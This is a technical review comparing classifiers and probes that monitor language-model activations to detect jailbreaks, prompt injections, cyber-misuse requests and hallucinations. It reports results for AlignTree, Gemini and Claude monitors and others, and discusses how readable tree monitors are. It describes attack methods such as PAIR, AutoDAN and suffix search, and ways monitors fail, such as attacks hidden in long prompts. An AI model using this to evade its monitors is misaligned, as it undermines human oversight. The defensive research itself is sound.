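Goren and colleagues tested AlignTree on three models each from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. They used four harmful test sets. One contains requests for malware, and another contains prompt injections, which are meant to make the model ignore its previous instructions. The other two contain new jailbreaks from PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until it works, and AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. They used GPT-4o and a list of refusal phrases to judge whether each attack had succeeded. The table gives attack success rates without and with AlignTree.

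| Test set | Average of nine models | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 35% → 13% | 91% → 4% | 31% → 29% |
| Prompt injection | 46% → 27% | 50% → 41% | 54% → 55% |
| PAIR | 31% → 12% | 51% → 6% | 36% → 13% |
| AutoDAN | 14% → 0.2% | 48% → 0% | 16% → 0% |

On Gemma-3-4B, AlignTree stopped many PAIR and AutoDAN attacks, the two kinds in the forest's training data, but almost no attacks of other kinds. The PAIR and AutoDAN tests used new prompts produced by the same methods as the training attacks, so they are weak evidence about unfamiliar jailbreaks.

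Prompt injection was the hardest test overall. None of the training sets was a collection of injections, and an order to ignore earlier instructions needn't include a harmful request. AlignTree sometimes caught injections anyway, and it cut their success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 58% to 1%. AutoDefense, in which several language-model agents discuss whether an exchange is harmful, was more reliable. On the three models in the paper's main comparison, injections succeeded 0% to 5% of the time with AutoDefense, compared with 18% to 41% with AlignTree. But AutoDefense took 1,028 seconds to run the malware test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, while AlignTree took 19.

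Success rates also combine the monitor's alarms with the model's own refusals, so they don't measure the monitor's recall. On Llama 3, AutoDAN succeeded at most 1% of the time even without AlignTree, so AlignTree had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

False alarms were rare on four sets of harmless questions, where all nine models had refusal rates within one percentage point of their unprotected versions. However, the questions covered everyday physics, school science and social situations, so they hardly resembled harmful requests. The XSTest questions would have been a harder test, but Goren and colleagues used them only for training. The sets were also small, at about 100 questions each, so a model with no false alarms on any of them could still have a true false alarm rate of up to about 0.75%.

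An appendix reports that AlignTree blocked all 39 prompts tested on each model in a white-box attack, which searches for a suffix that breaks a particular model. Only four or five of the prompts per model had succeeded without a monitor.

### Linear or RBF SVMs?

Goren and colleagues also retrained the forest with some of its inputs removed or replaced. The attack success rates below are averaged over the four harmful test sets and the three models in each family.

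| Inputs to the forest | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 46% | 18% | 31% |
| Refusal scores only | 36% | 8% | 27% |
| RBF SVMs only | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Refusal scores and linear SVMs | 22% | 9% | 15% |
| Refusal scores and RBF SVMs (AlignTree) | 8% | 10% | 21% |

The RBF kernel clearly helped on Qwen. Using linear SVMs instead raised the success rate (lower is better) from 4% to 61% on the malware test for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and from 1% to 53% on prompt injection for Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama, the kernel made no real difference, and the refusal scores alone did about as well as the full system. On Gemma, linear SVMs did better. For Gemma-3-12B, the success rate on malware was 8% with linear SVMs and 10% with RBF SVMs, and on prompt injection it was 29% with linear SVMs and 40% with RBF SVMs.

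Goren and colleagues attribute the refusal scores' failure on Qwen to weaker safety training. Qwen models refused fewer attacks to begin with, so their refusal direction may carry less information about harm. That would explain why the SVMs were necessary on Qwen, but not why the RBF kernel did worse on Gemma.

The low figure for RBF SVMs alone on Gemma is misleading, because on Gemma-3-4B that version of the forest refused every harmless question in all four sets. This is an extreme case of a problem with the whole ablation, which compares each version at a single threshold. One version may have stopped more attacks because its threshold was lower rather than because it ranked the prompts better. AUROCs, or attack success rates at a matched false positive rate, would have separated the two explanations.

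Small differences in these results also mean little. A monitor that only blocks requests can't make attacks more successful, yet the success rate of prompt injection rose by four points on both Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B when the forest used only refusal scores. The increase must come from randomness in the models' answers or in the judging. The forest's settings matter too. Goren and colleagues tried 36 combinations of number of trees, depth and minimum group size on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the success rate of PAIR averaged 14% with a standard deviation of 5 points, compared with 6% in the main results. These effects could explain the two-point gap on Gemma-3-12B, but the 57-point gap on malware is far too large.

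Neither the paper nor its appendix tests a well-regularised linear probe on the raw activations. The version with linear SVMs comes closest, but it still passes their scores through a forest. The ablation therefore provides some evidence for RBF kernels on some models, but no evidence on whether the forest was needed to combine the scores.

### Attacks that stand out at the first layer

An SVM can also take the activations directly as input. In *GUARD-SLM*, Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) trained an RBF SVM on the last token's activation at a single layer and tested it on nine families of jailbreak, including PAIR and AutoDAN. With the SVM in place on Llama-2-7B, eight families never succeeded and the ninth, called Jailbroken, succeeded 0.74% of the time. Two of the eight had success rates of only 0% and 1% without the SVM.

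The results by layer suggest that much of this success came from the form of the attacks. The table shows the share of prompts that the SVM detected on Llama-2-7B.

| Layer | Harmful requests without a jailbreak | Jailbroken | Each of the other eight families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.0% | 86.4% | 100% |
| 5 | 81.5% | 89.8% | 100% |
| 10 | 92.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 99.5% | 99.2% | 100% |

At layer 0, where the network has done very little processing, the SVM caught only about half of the plain harmful requests but every jailbreak from eight of the nine families. A jailbreak usually surrounds the request with other text, such as a role-play scene or a cipher, and the SVM probably recognised that text, since the activation data included examples from all nine families. Two tests would help to check this explanation. One would leave a family out of the training data, and the other would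 put harmless requests inside the same jailbreak text.

The figure for plain requests at later layers is more informative, because these requests contain no jailbreak text for the monitor to recognise. But Mia and colleagues report no false positive rate, although their evaluation data included 200 harmless instructions. Without that rate, 99.5% detection could reflect either a good monitor or a very low threshold.

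It's also unclear whether the SVM needed a curved boundary, because Mia and colleagues didn't report results for a linear SVM. They standardised the neurons and used the default γ, here 1/4096. The RBF SVM in the earlier example was almost linear at that value.

Nearest neighbours can also work on last-token activations. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) used them to reach an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.87 on jailbreaks and prompt injections, but had to recalibrate the threshold for each model.

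### A forest beside three other classifiers

Kadali and Papalexakis (2025), in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, tested four classifiers on the same inputs. They used 240 prompts for GPT-J, an older transformer, and 400 for Mamba-2, a language model that replaces attention with another mechanism. They stacked all the prompts' activations into a three-dimensional array, with axes for prompt, token position and neuron, and factorised it to get a short list of numbers for each prompt. The scores below are three of the 24 sets of results.

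| Activations | Random forest | RBF SVM | Linear SVM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, attention output, layer 26 | 94.5 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-J, layer output, layer 27 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| Mamba-2, mixer output, layer 32 | 93.5 | 94.2 | 92.7 | 93.0 |

The forest's lead in the first row may be due to a fitting problem in the other classifiers. The linear SVM scored exactly 77.1 on the attention outputs of all six GPT-J layers that Kadali and Papalexakis tested, while the forest's score varied from 80.4 to 94.5. Six different sets of inputs should rarely produce the same score. One possible cause is the scale of the inputs, since very small values can leave an SVM or logistic regression underfitted but don't affect trees. Kadali and Papalexakis don't mention rescaling the inputs.

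Where the linear SVM worked properly, it was about as good as the forest. The published scores are labelled F1, but nearly all correspond to whole numbers of correct prompts out of 240 or 400, so they are probably accuracies. If so, the linear SVM got seven more prompts right than the forest in the second row and three fewer in the third.

The factorisation also included the test prompts, but not their labels. A deployed monitor would have to compute the same short list of numbers for one new prompt at a time, which this experiment didn't test.

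### Trees on SAE features and attention maps

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a forest in commercial use. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, built it for the Japanese technology company Rakuten to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent. A separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message. An SAE converts its layer 12 activations into 32,768 features, which the forest uses to classify each token.

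Goodfire also tried logistic regression and XGBoost. The forest did best on SAE features and XGBoost did best on raw activations, so a tree-based method beat logistic regression on both. The main results leave out logistic regression, however, so it is unclear how much worse it did.

The forest reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data. It was 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, which performed comparably. But a smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned to do the task from the text itself did at least as well as the forest. Running a separate model on every message also gives up the main saving of activation monitoring. Goodfire defends the design by arguing that further classifiers can share the separate model's activations at almost no extra cost.

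Trees had less of an advantage in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which used SAE features to tell AI-written text from human writing. Logistic regression generally did about as well as XGBoost on these features, which suggests that their effects mostly add up, with few interactions for trees to capture. XGBoost had a much larger advantage on gram2vec, a set of features that describe grammatical style. In one setting XGBoost also beat logistic regression on SAE features, but only at high false positive rates, where a safety monitor would rarely operate.

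Boosted trees can also read attention maps, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one. Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, used them to predict whether a language model's code was wrong before anyone ran it. They expected wrong code to be more loosely connected to the prompt. For each attention head, one of the many parallel units in an attention module, they compute the main features as follows:

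1. Treat every token as a point, and set the distance between two tokens to 1 minus the attention between them.
2. Start with the prompt's tokens already connected to each other.
3. Add the other connections from the shortest to the longest, and note the distance at which each separate piece of the generated code joins the rest.
4. Add up these distances and divide by the number of generated tokens.

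Several variants of this measure give six features per head, so a model with 1,024 heads has 6,144 features. XGBoost classifies the code from these features. The training and test sets shared no programming problems. The table gives AUROCs for code from DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

| Benchmark | CodeTD | Best other attention-based detector | Asking a language model to check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
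| HumanEval | 0.864 | 0.817 | 0.573 |
| MBPP | 0.812 | 0.776 | 0.510 |
| BigCodeBench | 0.692 | 0.676 | 0.529 |

The lead on BigCodeBench, the most realistic of the three, is smaller than the variation between test folds. The other detectors use different features, so these figures don't show how much of the lead comes from XGBoost.

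## Do classical learners detect more than linear and neural probes?

On the evidence so far, classical learners usually don't detect more than linear and neural probes. In the largest direct comparison, which covered 113 tasks, logistic regression performed best more often than boosted trees, nearest neighbours or a small neural network. Neural probes have clearly improved on linear ones, but mostly by combining information from many tokens, which trees and SVMs don't do by themselves.

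A monitor can be more flexible than a linear probe in two ways. It can separate individual activations with a nonlinear boundary, as a forest, an RBF SVM or an MLP does. It can also learn how to combine the activations of many tokens, or of several layers, into one score.

### Linear, MLP, attention and recurrent probes

A linear probe gives each token t the score w·h_t + b. To get one verdict on a text of n tokens, the simplest method is to average:

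score = (1/n) Σ w·h_t + b

An MLP probe replaces the weighted sum with a small network. With one hidden layer, the score of a token is

s_t = v·max(0, A h_t + c)

Each row of A gives the weights for one sum of neurons, the maximum sets negative sums to zero, and v adds up what remains. Setting values to zero lets the MLP represent rules that no weighted sum can, such as "exactly one of these two conditions holds". With 4,096 neurons and 100 hidden units, the MLP has about 410,000 weights, while the linear probe has 4,097 including its constant.

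An attention probe also learns how much each token should count:

score = Σ exp(q·h_t) (v·h_t) / Σ exp(q·h_t)

The vector v scores the tokens, as in a linear probe, and the vector q sets their weights. Suppose a text has 990 ordinary tokens that score −1 and 10 harmful ones that score 5. Their plain average is −0.94, barely higher than it would be without the harmful tokens. If q·h_t is 0 for the ordinary tokens and 6 for the harmful ones, each harmful token counts 403 times as much as an ordinary one, and the score rises to 3.8. But if the text has a million tokens and the same 10 harmful ones, the weighted score falls to −0.98.

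A recurrent probe reads the tokens in order and keeps a memory. One simple design, the minGRU, updates each entry of its memory m as follows:

m_t = (1 − g_t) m_{t−1} + g_t c_t

The probe computes the new content c_t and the gate g_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the current activation. A gate near 0 preserves the memory, and a gate near 1 overwrites it. The probe can therefore retain information about a harmful request through a long stretch of program output, then lower its score when the model refuses. Both recurrent and attention probes can run during generation without reprocessing earlier text, because the recurrent probe stores its memory and the attention probe stores running totals for the numerator and denominator of its fraction.

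### Long prompts and Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings shaped the monitors that Google now runs on Gemini. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short prompts. The test set included attacks hidden in very long prompts filled with code.

The weighted error in the table covers nine test sets. It counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare.

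| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
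| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The first two rows use the same kind of linear probe, trained the same way, and differ only in how they combine the token scores. That change cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7% without a curved boundary. However, taking the highest moving average also produced many more false alarms, because a longer text has more chances to contain a high score by accident. The windowed attention probe addressed both the missed attacks and the false alarms. Training on long prompts gave about the same result but made training 22 times more expensive.

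All the attention probes first pass each activation through a two-layer MLP. Kramár and colleagues report no version without it, so their table doesn't separate the benefit of the MLP from that of attention. The linear probe may also have been at a disadvantage, because they tuned their training settings for larger probes. On a set of public tasks, the same linear design did much worse than logistic regression on the last token. But poor tuning can't explain the 99.1%, because a short attack has almost no effect on an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

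Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to search for better probe designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. After about 2,500 attempts, it found a probe with a weighted error of 2.5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the windowed attention probe's error.

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model monitors. The error was lowest when the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the error bars are wide.

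### Anthropic's linear probe over all layers

The monitor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* shows how far a linear probe can go. Anthropic's researchers joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector per token and fitted a single weighted sum to it. They made two changes to the usual training:

1. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token couldn't raise an alarm.
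2. They gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. Each conversation had a single label, and an ordinary training method would penalise the probe for giving low scores to the harmless opening of a conversation that later became harmful.

The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary chats, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat another fine-tuned classifier about a third as large. Leaving out either training change made the probe worse. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

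A probe of this kind uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token in the paper's example, while a language model with four billion parameters uses about eight billion. In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. It used an eighth as much computation as a similar two-stage system without a probe.

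Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier helped more than combining two text classifiers, because the probe and the Haiku classifier used different information and made more independent errors. The errors of a random forest trained on the same activations as the linear probe might be less independent of the probe's, because both would miss cases where the activations lack the relevant information.

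### Memory in a cyber-misuse probe

Alfano and colleagues tested more directly whether memory helps in November 2026, with the probe for Reflection AI's Beam model. The probe reduces each token's activation from 5,120 numbers to 64 features, then updates a minGRU with 128 entries. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages from conversations with AI agents, each a single request, action or explanation.

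They compared six neural designs. Each first applied a small non-linear network to every token, so the designs differed mainly in how they used earlier tokens. The table shows three of the designs and a text monitor, with thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations. The last two columns give the AUROC for false positive rates below 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

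| Monitor | Harmful passages caught | Harmless passages flagged | Ranking of passages | Ranking of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, current token only | 83.3% | 8.7% | 0.835 | 0.939 |
| Attention over all tokens so far | 88.4% | 16.7% | 0.786 | 0.930 |
| Recurrent (minGRU) | 93.1% | 10.8% | 0.884 | 0.950 |
| Kimi K3, reading the text | 72.7% | 7.2% | 0.781 | 0.910 |

Memory helped the recurrent probe find the harmful passage, but made little difference to how well it detected harmful conversations. The recurrent probe would therefore be more useful to an operator who wants to stop one dangerous answer than to one who reviews whole conversations. The attention probe was the worst of the three at ranking passages. One likely reason is that it averages over everything so far in the conversation, so a harmful request can keep the probe's score high after the model has refused.

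The recurrent probe had no such advantage on single requests, which have no earlier turns to draw on. On a set of 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests, the same restricted AUROC was 0.867 for the recurrent probe, 0.866 for the MLP and 0.873 for the attention probe. The recurrent probe also needed a lot of training data to outperform the MLP. With 10,000 training passages, the two did about equally well.

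The training labels mattered more than the architecture. When Alfano and colleagues trained a minGRU with one label per conversation instead of one per passage, its score for ranking requests fell from 0.900 to 0.641, while its score for ranking conversations rose slightly, from 0.947 to 0.958. Someone choosing between a forest and a neural probe may therefore gain more from better labels than from the choice of model.

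Alfano and colleagues did not include a linear probe, forest or SVM, so their results show the value of memory but not the value of applying a non-linear function to each activation.

### One activation, 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest test of that second kind of flexibility. Their 113 tasks include recognising toxic comments, judging whether an act is wrong, spotting front-page headlines and identifying which sport an athlete plays. They trained five kinds of probe on each task (two forms of logistic regression, nearest neighbours, XGBoost and an MLP), using up to 1,024 examples and only the last token. For each method, they tried ten settings, chose the best on validation data and measured its AUROC on a test set averaging 1,945 examples.

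Logistic regression without the compression step most often had the highest AUROC. Kantamneni and colleagues don't report an average for each method, so it isn't clear how far behind XGBoost was.

The search somewhat favoured logistic regression, which has one setting, the strength of its penalty. Ten values cover that setting well, but ten random combinations cover very little of the range of the eight settings tuned for XGBoost, which included the number of trees, their depth and the learning rate. The comparison also included no random forest or SVM, and few of the tasks involved dangerous requests. Still, a designer with limited time to tune a monitor faces much the same problem, so a method that works well with little tuning has a practical advantage.

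Converting the activations into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features didn't help either. For each of 113 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods, then repeated the selection with several SAE probes added. An SAE probe was picked on 14 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also had no overall advantage when there were as few as two training examples or when one class was rare, and they didn't beat logistic regression when some of the training labels were wrong.

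More than half of the apparent gain from SAE features came from reading more tokens than the baseline did. On 60 of the tasks, SAE probes that took each feature's highest value over the whole prompt beat a last-token baseline 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% for SAE probes that also used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added an attention probe, which can also use every token, to the baselines, the figure fell to 8.7%.

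### A signal that is mostly a shift in the average

Research on hallucination, in which a language model states something false as if it were true, helps explain why linear probes are so hard to outperform. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) gave three language models correct and incorrect answers from three datasets and compared classifiers of increasing complexity on the last token's activation at the best layer. The AUROCs are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

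| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One direction, the difference between the class averages | 0.834 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty | 0.952 |
| MLP with 256 hidden units | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the one direction | 0.499 |

The first four classifiers are all weighted sums of the neurons and differ only in how they choose the weights. Linear discriminant analysis, for instance, adjusts the difference between the class averages for correlations between neurons. The improvement from 0.834 to 0.952 thus came from better weights, not from a curved boundary. The MLP can fit a curved boundary, but its AUROC was within 0.002 of logistic regression in all nine cases.

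For logistic regression, the drop to chance in the last row is a mathematical necessity, though Lee and colleagues present it as evidence that the one direction is essential. Removing the difference between the class averages makes them identical, and the best weights are then all zero, whatever other differences remain. If one class formed a ring around the other, for example, logistic regression would still score 0.5, while an RBF SVM could separate them well. Training a forest or an RBF SVM on what remained would have tested for non-linear structure. The MLP result is better evidence that there was little such structure to use.

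They also tried twelve more elaborate designs, none of which was a tree, a forest or a kernel method. Eleven had AUROCs between 0.680 and 0.890, and the twelfth was meant only for transfer between datasets. Many of these designs replaced the activation with a summary, such as 12 numbers describing how its length changed from layer to layer. Their poor results show that discarding information hurts detection, but are little evidence of how a flexible classifier would do on the full activation.

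The strength of the penalty on the weights made a bigger difference than the choice between logistic regression and an MLP. On instruction-tuned models, a stronger penalty raised the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.935 to 0.957. A random forest that outperformed the logistic regression with the weaker penalty could therefore appear to have found non-linear structure when the linear probe was just overfitted.

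*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment. Three models, compressed to run on an ordinary graphics card, processed true and false answers from four datasets. The AUROCs of the linear and MLP probes differed by at most 0.01 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Each dataset had at most 400 examples, with a fifth kept for testing, so differences this small are noise.

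The two probes differed more in accuracy at a fixed threshold than in AUROC. On Aiersilan's simplest dataset, which included statements about capital cities and chemical symbols, the linear probe for Llama had an AUROC of 1.00 but only 93.3% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for the MLP. The linear probe ranked the statements almost perfectly, so its errors came from the 0.5 threshold. Moving the threshold would have removed most of them without a more flexible model.

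### Cases where the linear probe lost

Some results do favour non-linear probes. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liang and Wang in which MLPs beat linear probes at detecting hallucinations. Unlike in the experiments above, the probes judged individual tokens rather than complete answers, and the model wrote the text itself, freely. Either difference could have made the problem less linear.

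Kramár and colleagues also compared their probes with logistic regression on nine of the 113 public tasks. Their attention probe averaged an AUROC of about 0.98, compared with 0.95 for logistic regression on the last token. The two methods scored similarly on most of the tasks, but on commonsense morality, which involves classifying whether a described act is wrong, the attention probe scored 0.94 and logistic regression 0.83.

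Attention alone probably doesn't explain that gap. An attention probe by Kantamneni and colleagues, with no MLP, reached only 0.86 on the same task. Kramár and colleagues suggest that their MLP made the difference, although they also used ten sets of attention weights instead of one and a different training procedure. An advantage for a non-linear probe would make sense here, because whether an act is wrong often depends on a combination of details, such as who owned the object and whether they had agreed. Testing an MLP probe on only the last token would help settle the question, as would knowing XGBoost's score on this task alone.

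Attention can also make a probe worse. The simpler attention probe scored 0.935 at recognising journalists from their names, while logistic regression on the last token scored 0.961. For singers, the scores were 0.928 and 0.959. When a short prompt ends with the relevant name, attending to earlier tokens adds little, and the extra weights make the probe more likely to overfit.

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a six-layer MLP with more than 12 million parameters on the last token's activation from Llama 3.1 8B. It ran in under a millisecond and reached F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three collections of harmful and harmless material. On the third, it beat several guard models hundreds of times larger. But they did not test a linear probe, which would have had about 3,000 times fewer parameters, so the results don't show whether the MLP's size helped.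 A simple probe might also do well on the collection that produced the 99% score, since it contained plain requests with the jailbreaks left out.

A shortage of labels is a reason to use a less flexible classifier. With 200 or fewer examples, Lee and colleagues got the best results by first reducing the activation to three directions chosen for their relation to the labels. From about 500 examples, logistic regression on all the neurons did better. With so few labels, a random forest would probably also do better with a few such directions than with thousands of raw neurons.

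### Tokens, layers and the place of a forest

At least for long inputs, there is stronger evidence for making a probe more flexible in how it combines tokens than in how it reads a single activation. On long prompts to Gemini, changing how a probe combined tokens took it from near-total failure to detecting almost everything, and memory helped Reflection AI's probe find harmful passages. When a single activation already summarised the text, an MLP rarely improved much on a well-tuned linear probe.

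The evidence on whether using more layers helps is mixed. Anthropic's probe got steadily worse with fewer layers. For hallucinations, averaging the scores of separate probes on the five best layers raised the AUROC only from 0.952 to 0.954, and joining the activations of three layers into one vector lowered it to 0.870. A probe on a joined vector has more weights to learn, so it may need more data or a stronger penalty. Different kinds of attack may also be detectable at different depths, while the signal for a false answer seems to be similar across neighbouring layers.

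The three company studies didn't test a classical learner, so they don't rule one out for long conversations, but training one is difficult. An attention or recurrent probe learns its features, token weights and final score together, because training traces errors in the score back through every part and adjusts each one. A forest can't be trained this way, because a small change to a threshold usually leaves the output unchanged and so doesn't show which direction reduces the error. The designer has to decide how to combine the tokens first, then train the forest on the result.

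One workable design would be to run a linear probe on every token and give the forest a summary of the scores, such as the highest, the average, the last and the number above a threshold. The forest could then learn, for example, that a single high score matters less if the scores fall immediately afterwards.

Existing results suggest that trees and kernels may also help on single activations. RBF SVMs clearly helped AlignTree on Qwen, though not on Llama or Gemma, and Goodfire's XGBoost classifier beat logistic regression on raw activations at finding personal data. Goodfire's task, like Liang and Wang's, required classifying each token, which may be where non-linear classifiers are most likely to help. By the end of a prompt, the network has often combined the relevant details into a form that a linear probe can detect, but it may not have done so in the middle of a sentence. To flag a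 house number as personal data, for example, a classifier must detect both that the token is a number and that the surrounding text is an address. A tree can test for this combination directly.

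## Can a person read and audit the monitor?

Classical learners seldom detect more than a well-tuned linear probe, so the case for using one often rests on the claim that people can understand it. Decision trees have had that reputation for decades. But "interpretable" has no generally accepted definition, as *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) points out, and for a monitor it can mean at least three things:

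- A person can follow the calculation from the monitor's inputs to its alarm.
- Those inputs mean something to the person.
- The result explains what the monitored network is doing.

A monitor can have some of these properties without the others. A tree that tests three raw neurons is easy to follow, but its inputs mean nothing to most people. An MLP that combines five well-named scores has meaningful inputs, but its calculation is hard to follow. A short tree over well-named inputs may still reflect a coincidence in its training data rather than anything the network relies on.

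Auditability is separate from readability. A monitor is auditable if an outsider can reproduce a particular decision, test the monitor against a written specification, and trace an alarm to a fixed version, threshold and training set. This depends more on good records than on a simple model, so an MLP with complete records can be auditable. Even a five-line tree fails if nobody kept its training data, because its alarms can't be traced to a training set.

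Each step in the usual argument for decision trees holds only under certain conditions. The argument is that a small tree is readable and its inputs are meaningful, so a person can see why it raised an alarm and therefore find and fix its mistakes.

### Reading a single tree

The standard explanation for a tree's alarm is the path that the input took from the top of the tree to a leaf. This path is accurate, but it can be much longer than necessary. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives a small example, a path with the conditions x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The condition x₂ = 1 alone guarantees the prediction, so the explanation doesn't need x₁.

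Longer paths can mislead more. Suppose a monitor should raise an alarm if any of ten warning signs is present, and a tree tests for them one at a time. An input with only the tenth sign follows a path with ten conditions, nine of which record the absence of another sign. A reader could easily mistake those absences for reasons for the alarm.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that the number of unneeded conditions can be arbitrarily large, even in the smallest tree that computes a given function. They also found unneeded conditions in almost all the trees they examined, including textbook examples and trees that other researchers had optimised to be small. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) discusses a tree in which up to 60% of the features on some paths were unnecessary.

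For a single tree, the algorithms from Izza and colleagues remove the unneeded conditions from an explanation in negligible time, so a monitor could show the shortened version next to each alarm.

### From one tree to fifty

Each of AlignTree's 50 trees is six tests deep and can have up to 64 leaves, so the forest can have up to 3,200 leaves and put a single prompt through up to 300 tests. Anyone can follow one of these trees, but the alarm depends on all 50. Breiman called random forests "A+ predictors" but gave them an F for interpretability, as *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) recounts.

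A computer could search the forest for a short explanation, but this may take too long. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) worked out how hard it is to answer several questions about one decision. In the table, "easy" means the time needed grows moderately with the size of the monitor, and "hard" means no known algorithm is fast in every case.

| Question about an alarm | One tree | One linear probe | A forest | A neural network |
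|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are these inputs enough to guarantee the alarm, whatever the others are? | easy | easy | hard | hard |
| How few inputs would have to change to cancel it? | easy | easy | hard | hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | hard | easy | harder still | harder still |

The linear probe does at least as well as the tree on all three questions. The last question is hard for a tree because the methods for shortening a path find an explanation from which no condition can be removed, but a different, shorter explanation may exist.

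How hard a forest is to explain depends more on the number of trees than on their size. The algorithms Bassan and colleagues describe take time that grows roughly as m^k for k trees with m leaves each. Three trees with 64 leaves each give about 262,000 combinations, while 50 such trees give about 2 × 10^90. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. These are worst-case results. Other researchers use logic solvers to look for explanations in actual forests, so a particular forest may be easier to explain than the theory suggests.

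Bassan and colleagues also show that explanations become hard with as few as two linear models if each model casts a vote. A monitor that instead adds the raw scores of two linear probes on the same activation is itself a linear probe, so it stays easy to explain.

### How linear probes, SVMs and MLPs explain an alarm

A linear probe's score splits exactly into one contribution per neuron. Compared with an average activation, neuron i contributes

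w_i (h_i − average of h_i)

and these contributions add up to the difference between this score and the average one. An auditor can rank all 4,096 of them without any approximation. But the ranking is less informative than it looks, because neurons are correlated. If two neurons carry nearly the same information, small changes in the training data can shift weight from one to the other without affecting the probe's verdicts.

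A person can trace an RBF SVM's alarm to readable examples, since each support vector comes from a training prompt. This helps if a few similar prompts account for most of the score. With a small γ, all the similarities can be nearly equal, as in the earlier example with 4,096 independent neurons, and thousands of support vectors then each contribute a little. A nearest-neighbour monitor always provides a short list of examples, but prompts with similar activations may not be alike in a way people would recognise.

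An MLP with one hidden layer is also a weighted sum, as long as the same hidden units stay on. An auditor can therefore compute exact contributions for a given activation. But another activation may switch on different units, which changes the weights, so the explanation for one alarm may not apply to the next.

### What does neuron 139,445 mean?

A reader could work out which number the rule "neuron 139,445 is at most −1.788" tests. In the CLIP layer that Gopinath and colleagues studied, which has 1,024 numbers at each of 257 positions, it is number 181 at position 136, counting from zero. But the reader still wouldn't know what a low value there means.

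Individual neurons are hard to interpret partly because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Articles in the Transformer Circuits Thread explain the superposition hypothesis, under which a network stores concepts as nearly perpendicular directions in activation space. The space has room for many more of these directions than there are neurons, so one neuron takes part in representing many concepts. A decision tree that splits on that neuron's activation is therefore splitting on a mixture of those concepts.

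When a tree takes the scores of other classifiers as inputs, a person can read only the last step of the calculation. A tree in AlignTree might test whether the SVM at a certain layer gives a probability above 0.8. That is easier to understand than a test on a neuron's value, because a high score means the activation resembles those of harmful prompts. But the reader can't tell which property of the prompt raised the SVM's score.

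### Named scores and written rules

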